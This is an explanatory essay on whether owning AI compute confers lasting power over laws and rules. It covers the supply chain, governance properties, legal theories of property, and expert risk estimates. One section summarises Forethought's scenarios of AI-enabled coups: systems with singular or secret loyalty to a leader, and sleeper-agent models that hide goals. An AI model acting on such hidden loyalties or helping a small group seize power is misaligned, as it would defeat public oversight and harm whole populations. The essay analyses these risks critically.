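# Concentration of AI Compute and Whether Control of Hardware Gives Lasting Power over Rules

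## What compute is, and what it means to have power over rules

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. It is expensive and scarce, and a handful of technology companies own most of it. Because of this concentration, some writers expect whoever owns the most hardware to set the rules that everyone else lives under. Others reply that a company keeps its machines only because courts, police and legislatures protect its ownership, and that these institutions can stop doing so. The disagreement is partly about what the hardware is and partly about what "setting the rules" could mean.

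### From chip to cluster to tenant

The basic unit of compute is the accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Accelerators differ considerably in speed, so analysts convert them to a common measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and states the result in H100-equivalents. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is rough because it leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how useful a chip is.

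A cluster is many accelerators linked so that they can work on one task. Clusters are used for training, in which a model adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as it processes huge quantities of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but models answer so many requests that inference uses most of the total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from Nvidia and from Amazon's cloud business that put inference's share at 80 to 90 per cent, and suggests that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. The estimates are several years old, but someone with more chips can still run more copies. If the copies do work that people used to do, having more chips means having more labour.

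Many parties have to cooperate before anyone owns a cluster, as the production of a single accelerator shows. Nvidia designs Blackwell, the accelerator that Epoch AI believes fills the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, but does not manufacture it. Manufacture begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. ASML's *Our products* describes the technology as unique to the firm. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to build up circuits on a silicon wafer, which it cuts into separate pieces called dies. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90 per cent and estimates that it makes the dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

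The dies then need memory that can supply data fast enough to keep them running. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Packaging joins the two, about eight weeks before shipment. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS, places dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Blackwell uses a newer variant with small silicon bridges. A Blackwell teardown for TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found two processor dies, each close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and eight memory stacks from SK Hynix. Moving one step of production to a new country does not automatically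 move the others. NVIDIA celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's factory in Phoenix, Arizona, in *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*, but in late 2025 all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were still in Taiwan. The trade publication I-Connect007 expected the Arizona wafers to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging until a plant in Arizona opens, probably in 2027 or 2028.

Server makers build the packaged chips into racks, which go to a data centre. At Abilene, the company Crusoe put up the buildings, and Oracle began delivering Nvidia racks in June 2025, as RCR Wireless reported in *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Epoch AI estimates that by November 2026 the campus held just over a million H100-equivalents, with 824 megawatts of power for the computers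 and a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

Oracle is the owner here and OpenAI the tenant, which is a common arrangement. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent the vast majority of the compute they use. Some owners rent to their competitors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, which owns a site in Memphis, as a user of that site alongside Anthropic and Cursor. "Control of hardware" can therefore mean owning it or using it, and the owner and the user are often different companies. Ownership itself can be a little unclear, since outside investors may hold a joint stake in a data centre, and a company may have pledged its cluster as collateral for a loan.

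### Four properties that set compute apart

Sastry and colleagues argued to policymakers that compute is a good place to regulate AI because it has four properties that AI's other ingredients mostly lack.

AI compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that needs a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling. Epoch AI finds these sites using permits, company statements and satellite pictures of cooling equipment. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Satellite pictures reveal much less about what the computers are doing. Sastry and colleagues also concede that an owner might hide a facility underground or inside another industrial site.

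Compute is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep other people from using it, most simply by unplugging it. It is also rival, because while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. In one commercial example, developers planned an expansion next to the Abilene campus for OpenAI and Oracle, but according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, Microsoft ended up with the site and the nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents it should eventually hold.

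It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, so a government can write a threshold into a rule. The United States did this in October 2023, when an executive order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the ease of writing such a threshold is no guarantee that it stays written.)

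Finally, compute comes from a concentrated supply chain. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored each step on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud services scored 1,410, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography about 10,000. The cloud score may be off because it uses revenue as a stand-in for installed hardware, but the gap is large. By this measure, the most concentrated steps belong to suppliers rather than to the companies that own clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a proposal for verifying international agreements, would have inspectors follow every advanced chip from fabrication to installation, which is practical only because so few factories exist.

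Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, as follows. The ratings are qualitative judgements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | High |

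Data and algorithms score lower because they are information. A company can keep them secret for a while, but once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost without depriving anyone else of them. In the 1970s the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Trained models fall in between. Few organisations can produce the best ones, but a thief who copies the parameters can run the model on fairly modest hardware.

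This difference explains why claims about physical power attach to hardware and not to code. To keep people away from an algorithm, a company needs intellectual property law, contracts and criminal penalties. To keep them away from a chip, it needs a switch. But the switch works for whoever has possession, and nothing in the four properties favours private owners. A government that can find a cluster, measure it and cut it off can do so to the cluster's owner. Indeed that was the original point of the list. (Several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for general readers, call suspicion on that score healthy.)

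### Three kinds of power over rules

Effective rules are the constraints people actually live under, whether they come from statute, contract, company policy or the design of a system. Someone can have power over these rules in at least three ways, and it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another.

Lawmaking is the power to set rules that bind everyone in a territory, including people who never agreed to them, with courts and police to enforce them. No owner of a compute cluster has this power, but even quite small public bodies do. Epoch AI notes, for example, a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, the site of one of the Stargate projects. Companies can, however, lobby lawmakers. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who describes a loop in which a dominant firm has the money and the incentive to gain political influence, which then protects its dominance. Sastry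 and colleagues raise the same concern, which they call regulatory capture. This influence is real power, but the company exercises it through a legislature or agency that could decide otherwise.

Terms-setting is the power to decide who may use a system and on what conditions. A cloud company chooses its customers, and a model developer chooses which requests its model will refuse. These terms bind only people who want the service, and they are ordinary commercial conditions unless those people have no alternative, in which case they work much like law. Sastry and colleagues compare compute providers to social media companies, which already decide what people may say on their platforms. In 2024 they saw no sign that compute providers were using their leverage for political or ideological ends, though they allowed that this could change. They also describe how governments could use this power,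 with regulators writing the conditions of access and cloud companies enforcing them.

Immunity is the power to break a rule openly and suffer no consequence that matters. Evasion is breaking a rule in secret to avoid the consequences. For example, smugglers have brought Nvidia chips into mainland China in violation of United States export controls, and Epoch AI keeps a separate estimate of those chips. The smugglers hide their shipments because, unlike a company with immunity, they can be punished.

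### Three versions of the thesis

The claim that control of hardware gives power over rules has physical, enforcement and legal versions. They differ on where the power comes from, and so on what would end it.

In the physical version of the argument, facts about the machines are enough to establish the owner's power. Compute is scarce, other people depend on it, and the owner can cut them off, so they will do as the owner wishes. Chips are excludable, which supports the claim that the owner can cut people off. But the conclusion also assumes that people cannot manage without the machines and that nobody can force the owner to switch them back on. The argument also overlooks the owner's dependence on others. The Abilene campus has a power capacity about equal to the city of San Diego's average draw, and it needed permits, a substation and gas turbines before it could run. Whoever controls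 the fuel, the grid connection or the land can also shut it down.

The enforcement version also assumes that AI could replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and tax clerks, who can refuse, and the need to keep them willing limits what a ruler can do. If AI systems (with robots for physical work) could replace them, an owner with enough compute would no longer need their consent, and inference capacity would set the number of enforcers. This is a prediction, so the fact that technology companies obey courts today does not refute it. For it to come true, the AI systems must do the work reliably. The owner of the chips must also control what the systems do, which is far from obvious where Oracle owns the chips and the model belongs to OpenAI. Finally, the state, which also buys AI, must not acquire this capacity before the owner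 does.

According to the legal version, an owner's power comes from legal choices, which people can change. Oracle can charge for the use of its chips because a court would protect its title and enforce its contracts. Permits decide where a data centre may stand. ASML is a good example, since no other company can make its most advanced machines, yet it cannot sell them wherever it likes. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes Dutch, European Union and United States export rules that affect its business, including a Dutch decision to require licences for a further group of measuring and inspection systems from January 2025. The owner's power need not be weak, because legal arrangements can survive for generations, especially when the people who benefit from them help to write them. On this view, though, a change in the law could end that power even if all the hardware stayed where it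 was.

The physical and legal versions usually predict the same behaviour, because owners and governments want compatible things. Their predictions differ when a public authority gives an order that the owner is determined to refuse.

### Three tests of whether the power lasts

A lead in hardware might last for eighteen months or for decades, whichever version is right. Evidence on three questions can settle how long.

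Keeping control of compute depends on renewing the hardware, because clusters fall behind quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held it. At that pace, a record holder that stopped building would have an eighth of the record capacity after 21 months. Renewal also depends on suppliers. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three makers of high-bandwidth memory as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Even the owner of the world's largest cluster could lose its position if suppliers served other customers first.

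Others may be able to get an equivalent without buying the same chips. They might rent capacity, use a larger number of slower chips, or wait for better methods to reduce the compute that a task requires. Sastry and colleagues note that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls over time, while the compute needed to reach the frontier rises. So if an owner's power over others depends on having the best model, rivals may stay behind for as long as more compute keeps producing better models. If last year's model is good enough for the purpose, they will catch up, though an owner with more chips can still run more copies. The concentration of the supply chain could also fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions against basing policy on that concentration and reports conflicting assessments of China. One analyst places the country generations behind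 in areas such as EUV lithography, while another says its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

A holder's control of compute depends on whether someone stronger can take the hardware or switch it off. Large clusters are vulnerable because they cannot move and are hard to hide. For a tenant, the stronger party is the owner. For an owner, it is usually the government on whose territory the building stands, and for a country that relies on foreign data centres, it may be a foreign company or state. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and warn that attackers could seize such a kill switch. A government whose own offices run on a company's servers may have every legal and physical means of closing them and still decide that doing so would do it too much harm. The useful evidence is therefore what governments have done when a company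 refused them.

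## The argument that owners of compute will set a society's rules

What governments did to defiant companies in the past is a good guide to the future only if both sides go on depending on the same things. Governments have had police and soldiers to carry out their orders, and companies mostly have not. According to the enforcement version of the thesis, AI will change this. Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

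1. What AI systems can do, and how many of them can work at once, depends on compute.
2. Compute is scarce, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it.
3. AI labour will replace human labour, including that of soldiers, police and officials.
4. The need for many people's cooperation has restrained rulers.
5. Whoever controls AI labour will not need that cooperation and will escape the restraint.

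The conclusion is that the owners of compute will set the effective rules. This follows only if the owners also control AI labour, which none of the five premises establishes. The claims about capability, scarcity and past rulers concern things that have already happened, so evidence can test them now. The claims that AI will replace officials and soldiers, and so free a ruler from restraint, are forecasts.

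### More compute, more capability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and so did compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which compute is used both to train AI systems and to do the research that produces better algorithms. In this model, slower growth in compute means slower growth in capability. The result depends partly on the assumption that AI systems will not improve their own software so fast that extra hardware hardly matters.

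Better methods also help those with little hardware. Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a range of 16 to 60 times. But Epoch AI also has evidence that some algorithmic advances help only at large scale.

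Compute alone is not enough to produce a leading model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that had been able to spend the billions a leading model costs, and judged that three of them had little to show for the money. Meta, one of the three, had been through years of leadership changes and had never produced a leading general-purpose model. The first premise therefore holds, for now, only in the sense that developers need compute to build a leading model.

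The number of AI workers may matter as much as their quality for power over other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar estimate that one AI project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will by then need no more computation than a human brain does for the same work. If it needs a thousand times more, the equivalent workforce would be 5 to 50 million people, which is still larger than any army.

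### Scarcity and who can go elsewhere

Compute is scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. Owners can withhold compute, but that gives them power only over customers who cannot get it elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so the developers best known to the public were far from controlling the supply. To withhold compute from a whole society, one owner would have to hold most of it, or several would have to act together.

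Open-weight models do not remove compute scarcity, because someone still has to run them. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make a similar point about capital in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, arguing that a free model does little for people who lack the money to use it or profit from it. They worry mainly that AI makes it easy to extract the value from what journalists and researchers publish, so the gains go to whoever already has the scale to exploit it. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", one or a few actors would hold most financial, informational and market power. They propose that producers of information bargain collectively over its use in AI. If that worked, people without chips would have some bargaining power over those who own them, at least for as long as AI companies want new human work to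 train on.

### Machines in place of workers and soldiers

The argument depends mainly on the forecast that AI will replace human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives economic reasons to expect this. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking. Firms that insist on close human supervision may lose business to firms that don't. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the compute, while a human expert needs years of training. And when people expect machines to take over an occupation, they have less reason to train for it, which speeds up the replacement.

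These are reasons why firms would replace people if the technology were good enough, but they are not evidence that it will be. Labour's share of output in the United States is one indicator to watch. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI were replacing workers in general, rather than moving them between jobs, that share should fall and stay down.

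Soldiers and police officers do physical work, so better chatbots will not replace them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but concedes that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Armies are also cautious buyers. Forethought expects military competition to erode this caution, since each state will fear that its rivals have automated first. It adds that coup plotters would not need a fully automated army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

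### Why rulers have needed people

Until now, rulers have depended on people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive. States need tax revenue, so they have reason to keep citizens productive. Even in democracies, tax collection and public order rely on most people complying without constant coercion. Individual soldiers can restrain a government by refusing orders, and if it harms the population they come from, soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who linked the state's reliance on its citizens to the growth of more inclusive institutions, and they explain mass schooling partly by the need for educated workers.

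History supports only a modest version of this premise. Many regimes have found enough willing people to carry out atrocities. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and make the narrower claim that regimes which relied on people still had to meet some basic human needs or eventually collapse. The need for cooperation has limited how bad a government can get and how long it can last, though many people have suffered greatly within that limit.

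*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases an argument about incentives on the same dependence. The name alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their ordinary citizens worse than other countries do. Most governments pay for schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies pay good salaries because they need skilled staff. A government that lives on oil money gets little return from educating its citizens, and Drago and Laine fear that AI will put every government in that position. Revenue would come from AI companies and firms that use AI, and states would compete to attract them. A state that taxed them heavily to support everyone else might fall behind.

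Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold if corporate taxes' share of government revenue climbs towards the share that oil supplies in a petrostate. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They also concede that the curse can be avoided, as in Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has shared the proceeds widely.

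In the intelligence curse, an owner of compute is first of all a very large taxpayer. This can give the owner influence even without robots, because a government that depends on a few companies' taxes has good reason to write rules they like. It also has good reason to keep those companies under its control.

### Turning one kind of power into another

The premise that AI labour frees its controller from restraint is complicated because there is more than one kind of power to acquire. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. Some writers on AI have used these categories to describe how a small group could gain nearly all power.

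Economic power shifts as machines replace workers, because income then goes to the owners of capital, a much smaller group, whether they are AI developers, chip makers or businesses that use AI. Military power shifts if drones and robots replace soldiers, because commanders no longer need troops who agree to fight. Ideological power shifts towards whoever runs the systems that recommend, write and argue, and AI is already good at persuasion. Political power mostly follows from these three, since people use money, force and popularity to gain it, but societies have also used it to take some of the other kinds of power away from those who had too much.

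Mann's sources of power are fairly independent of each other. A senior security official may find it hard to get rich, for example, and a billionaire commands no troops. In Mann's account, owning compute is economic power, which the owner would still have to convert into the other kinds. To do that, the owner needs others to sell them weapons, pass the laws they want or look away, and for now those others are people who can refuse.

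### AI-enabled coups

Forethought describes in more detail how a small group might get around those refusals. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and it expects data centres to cost hundreds of billions. Because building a leading model is expensive and serving each additional customer costs little, the industry has many features of a natural monopoly. The number of projects could also shrink if the first project to automate AI research pulls ahead of the others, or if governments merge projects to pool compute or to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. A US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. The leading project could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

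Some of this has happened since Forethought published its account in April 2025. By May 2026, Second Thoughts considered OpenAI and Anthropic the two leading companies. In November 2026, METR reported on Anthropic's internal data, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development being around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.3 to 3 times and thought that AI research done by AI probably explained most of it. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, which makes the result hard to check. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up its research, but noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.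 Two companies competing closely is also still some way from one company being far ahead of all the others.

Forethought expects concentration to continue inside the surviving projects. Employees often use versions of a model with few safeguards, while the public gets a restricted version months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably let fewer people use them. Chief executives could demand exemptions from these limits, citing productivity, and heads of state could do the same, citing national security. Researchers currently need access to the best models to do their jobs, but automating research would remove them too. In the end, a handful of people might command a huge AI workforce whose abilities nobody outside knows. Forethought describes three ways they could then seize power.

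- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders replace staff with AI systems that openly obey them. Under pressure of war, for example, an army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. The head of state could then give them an illegal order and have some prospect of their obeying it.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that, until the army bought one.
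- **Exclusive access.** A few people have much better AI than everyone else, and use it to design weapons, hack into military robots or out-plan their opponents. This needs no AI in the army or the civil service, because the group could build a force of its own in secret.

The evidence for the three is thin, since no such coup has happened. On secret loyalty, researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that slipping it into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. On exclusive access, Mowshowitz's article includes the observation that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, which is a first step toward exclusive access but falls far short of it. Forethought says that all three depend on AI much more advanced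 than any that existed when it wrote. Openly or secretly loyal systems also have to be widely used in governments and armies before anyone can stage a coup with them.

In Forethought's account, compute sets the cost of entry and helps leading companies stay ahead, and executives can divert a company's share of it to their own projects. But the people Forethought expects to attempt a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, not companies that only own data centres.

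### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose their power without anybody seizing it. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to run. If AI supplies the work and thought, that need disappears. Deliberate steering also weakens, since people without wages have less to spend and strikes have less effect. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will collect the reward more efficiently than people did. The damage also spreads between systems. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend part of the profit on influencing legislation and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Past some point, people can no longer get their influence back.

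In the milder version of this outcome, people remain comfortable and still vote, but the politicians they elect ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to draft them. Rose Hadshar described a similar outcome to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, with a few oligarchs in place of the AI systems. In her version, the candidate who promises the best material benefits wins each election and everyone gets richer, while the oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment out of public view. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford the basics.

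There is a long way to go before either. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1 per cent, and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. (Almost six billion live without free and fair elections.)

Gradual disempowerment is a problem for the argument that compute owners will set a society's rules, because the owners may lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI labour may become too fast, too large and too complex for anyone to supervise. An owner might then have legal title to many chips but little control over what happens on them.

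The account also has an obvious weakness in that hardly anyone in it fights back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) points out that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario makes matters worse, as if societies would not notice and react. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects organised opposition, serious conflict and reversals, some of them before the technology arrives, because people also act on what they expect to happen.

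This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the natural course of events, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Ordinary people get much of their leverage against the powerful from refusing to work, pay or fight. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI makes such refusals easy to ignore, opposition has to succeed while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička doesn't promise that it will, and he lists lock-in, where early choices become hard to undo, among the forces he expects to shape events.

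### How bad experts think it is

A high concentration of compute and AI labour would not by itself cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts one must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They add that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either, since it may be hard to monitor. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for cases in which most of the world's people suffer severe and lasting disempowerment. Four companies that own most of the accelerators may overcharge their customers for decades without coming close to that.

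Nobody can measure how likely the further steps are, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from a large panel of specialists. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. It recruited 272 experts in 37 countries through invitations, referrals and an open form. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. The three rounds took place monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts considered 24 risks from an existing catalogue. For each risk within their own expertise, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming the world carries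 on as usual and once assuming it takes pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks by average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, just behind the three that tied for first. The experts gave it an 18.0 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) and an 11 per cent chance with precautions. Of all the experts, 23.5 per cent named it among their three greatest worries, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

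The 18 per cent covers a broad category that includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is not the chance of a coup. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democratic norms. A few large companies could plausibly cause that much financial harm without overthrowing a government. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also found that experts disagreed particularly sharply about power centralisation, which has no historical base rate. The study is decent evidence that specialists take the risk seriously, but it does little to establish how large the risk is.

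Its ratings of who is responsible bear more directly on hardware. For nearly every risk, the experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators. They gave less to infrastructure providers, which they also rated the least vulnerable to the risks. That group includes suppliers of data as well as compute, so the ratings are a slightly imprecise measure of how the experts see compute owners. Still, the experts apparently do not think chip owners are in charge.

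### Tenants, landlords and eviction

Training determines what a model does and whom it obeys. Whoever trains and instructs it can make it follow the law, the chief executive or the president, and that party often rents the hardware, as OpenAI does from Oracle at Abilene. If AI labour ever replaces soldiers and officials, the developer, rather than the owner of the hardware, will determine whom it obeys.

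In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, asks who would rule the "country of geniuses in a data center" described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He suggests the AI company that owns the data centre, or the AI itself. He doesn't mention an AI company that rents the data centre, although Anthropic rents most of its compute. Barak argues that nobody has to be the ruler. Larger systems do need larger data centres, but he thinks legislators and institutions can still choose how to distribute control over them.

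Defenders of the thesis can reply that an owner can cut off a developer that rents its compute. Without chips, the developer cannot run its models, and replacing a million H100-equivalents at short notice would be extremely hard while demand exceeds supply. The threat of being cut off should therefore give the owner a say in how the developer behaves. This amounts to a veto, which is less than the thesis requires, because the owner can stop the developer's AI labour but cannot direct it. Oracle, for example, could shut down OpenAI's models at Abilene but could not order them to work for Oracle.

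Some owners do not face this problem. Google develops leading models and runs them on its own chips, and SpaceXAI uses part of its own site in Memphis. The argument that compute gives power is strongest when the company that trains the models also controls the hardware they run on. An owner without a good model could also run an open-weight one, and would then control AI workers slightly behind the newest.

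Owners who rent out compute can cut off a customer, but this power has practical limits. A customer with several suppliers can survive losing one, while the owner loses income that may be what pays for the machines. The owner also has to act in time, and may know very little about what the customer's models are doing on its chips, especially if the customer is hiding a secret loyalty. Robots and drones that carry their own processors would keep working after the data centre shut down. A customer who has paid and disputes the cutoff can also go to court, where the owner must either accept the ruling or fall back on physical possession of the building.

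## Whether the owner's power comes from the machines or from the law

Possession of a building is a physical fact, while ownership is a claim about how other people must behave. People often have one without the other. A squatter possesses a house that belongs to somebody else, and a landlord living abroad owns a house without controlling its front door. *Property and Sovereignty* (Cohen, 1927) bases an account of private power on this distinction. Morris Cohen was a philosopher lecturing to law students, who had learned to separate *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. He thought this separation was misleading because a right in a thing is always a right against other people.

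Cohen argues that property law lets owners exclude other people but does not ensure that owners can use what they own. A farmer may be too ill to plough a field, but the law still keeps everyone else off it unless the farmer consents. That consent is worth little if other people can manage without the field, but if they need it to live, the farmer can demand a great deal in return, including work and obedience. Cohen concludes that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings". Feudal lords received service directly from the people on their land. A modern tenant works for somebody else and pays part of the wages as rent, which makes the command harder to see.

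In Cohen's view, owners also have something like a power to tax, because the law determines what they will acquire in future as well as what they may keep. When a court entitles a gas company to a 6 per cent return, it gives the company a share of goods that nobody has produced yet.

On this account, an owner has power only if other people need what it owns and the state will keep them away from it. Hardware can be something people need, but without the state's help, the owner of a cluster controls only as much of it as its own guards can defend.

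Cohen's best evidence is English land. For centuries a tangle of inheritance rules made large estates hard to sell, and learned reformers mocked the rules without getting them changed. He thought the reformers had missed the point, which was that unsellable land kept political power in the same families. A budget that passed in 1910 taxed land in order to force it onto the market. The House of Lords lost its effective power in the fight, and legislation in 1925 cleared away much of what remained of the old rules. The fields themselves had not changed. (Falling farm rents had been weakening these families for decades, which Cohen leaves out, so the law was not the only cause.)

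### Coercion without an order

Robert Hale, who taught law at Columbia, had already asked how legally free people come to do what owners want. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) considers people with no land or savings. The law forbids them to take the baker's bread or plant wheat in somebody else's field, so they need wages, which they can get only on terms that some employer accepts. They can turn down any one employer but not all of them, even though no statute orders them into a factory.

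In Hale's view, owners and workers can each put pressure on the other. Workers may lawfully withhold their labour, and a factory earns nothing without it. Who gives way depends on how long each side can hold out and on which refusals the law protects. Hale later wrote in *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty* that freedom of contract involved more coercion, and a larger role for government, than people generally realised.

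AI developers that rent compute can turn down any one chip owner but not all of them, and the owners need the developers' rent.

*Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay defending markets, questions where Hale's logic leads and notes that progressive law professors and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari both now quote him against capitalism. If every right to exclude is coercive, so is a household's locked front door, and calling the owner of a data centre coercive tells us nothing particular about that owner. It makes more sense to treat coercion as a matter of degree, which depends on how badly people need the thing and how many others could supply it. This returns the argument to Cohen's condition about need.

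Another objection is that ownership and government are different in kind. Arthur Ripstein's *Property and Sovereignty* (2017), which shares Cohen's title, treats it as a mistake to think of the state as a very large owner, or of an owner as a sort of public steward. The objection is fair. Oracle may be able to evict OpenAI from Abilene, but it cannot fine a resident of the city who has never dealt with the company. Under the distinction drawn earlier, property lets an owner set terms, but lawmaking stays with the state.

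Thomas Merrill, a property scholar at Columbia, accepts that ownership and the state both govern people but disputes Cohen's implication that one grows as the other shrinks. His *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience* (2017) argues that how much help owners want from the state depends on whom they are dealing with. They want plenty of it against strangers and in deals with buyers and borrowers, but they want the state to hold back in their relations with neighbours or with people who share the property.

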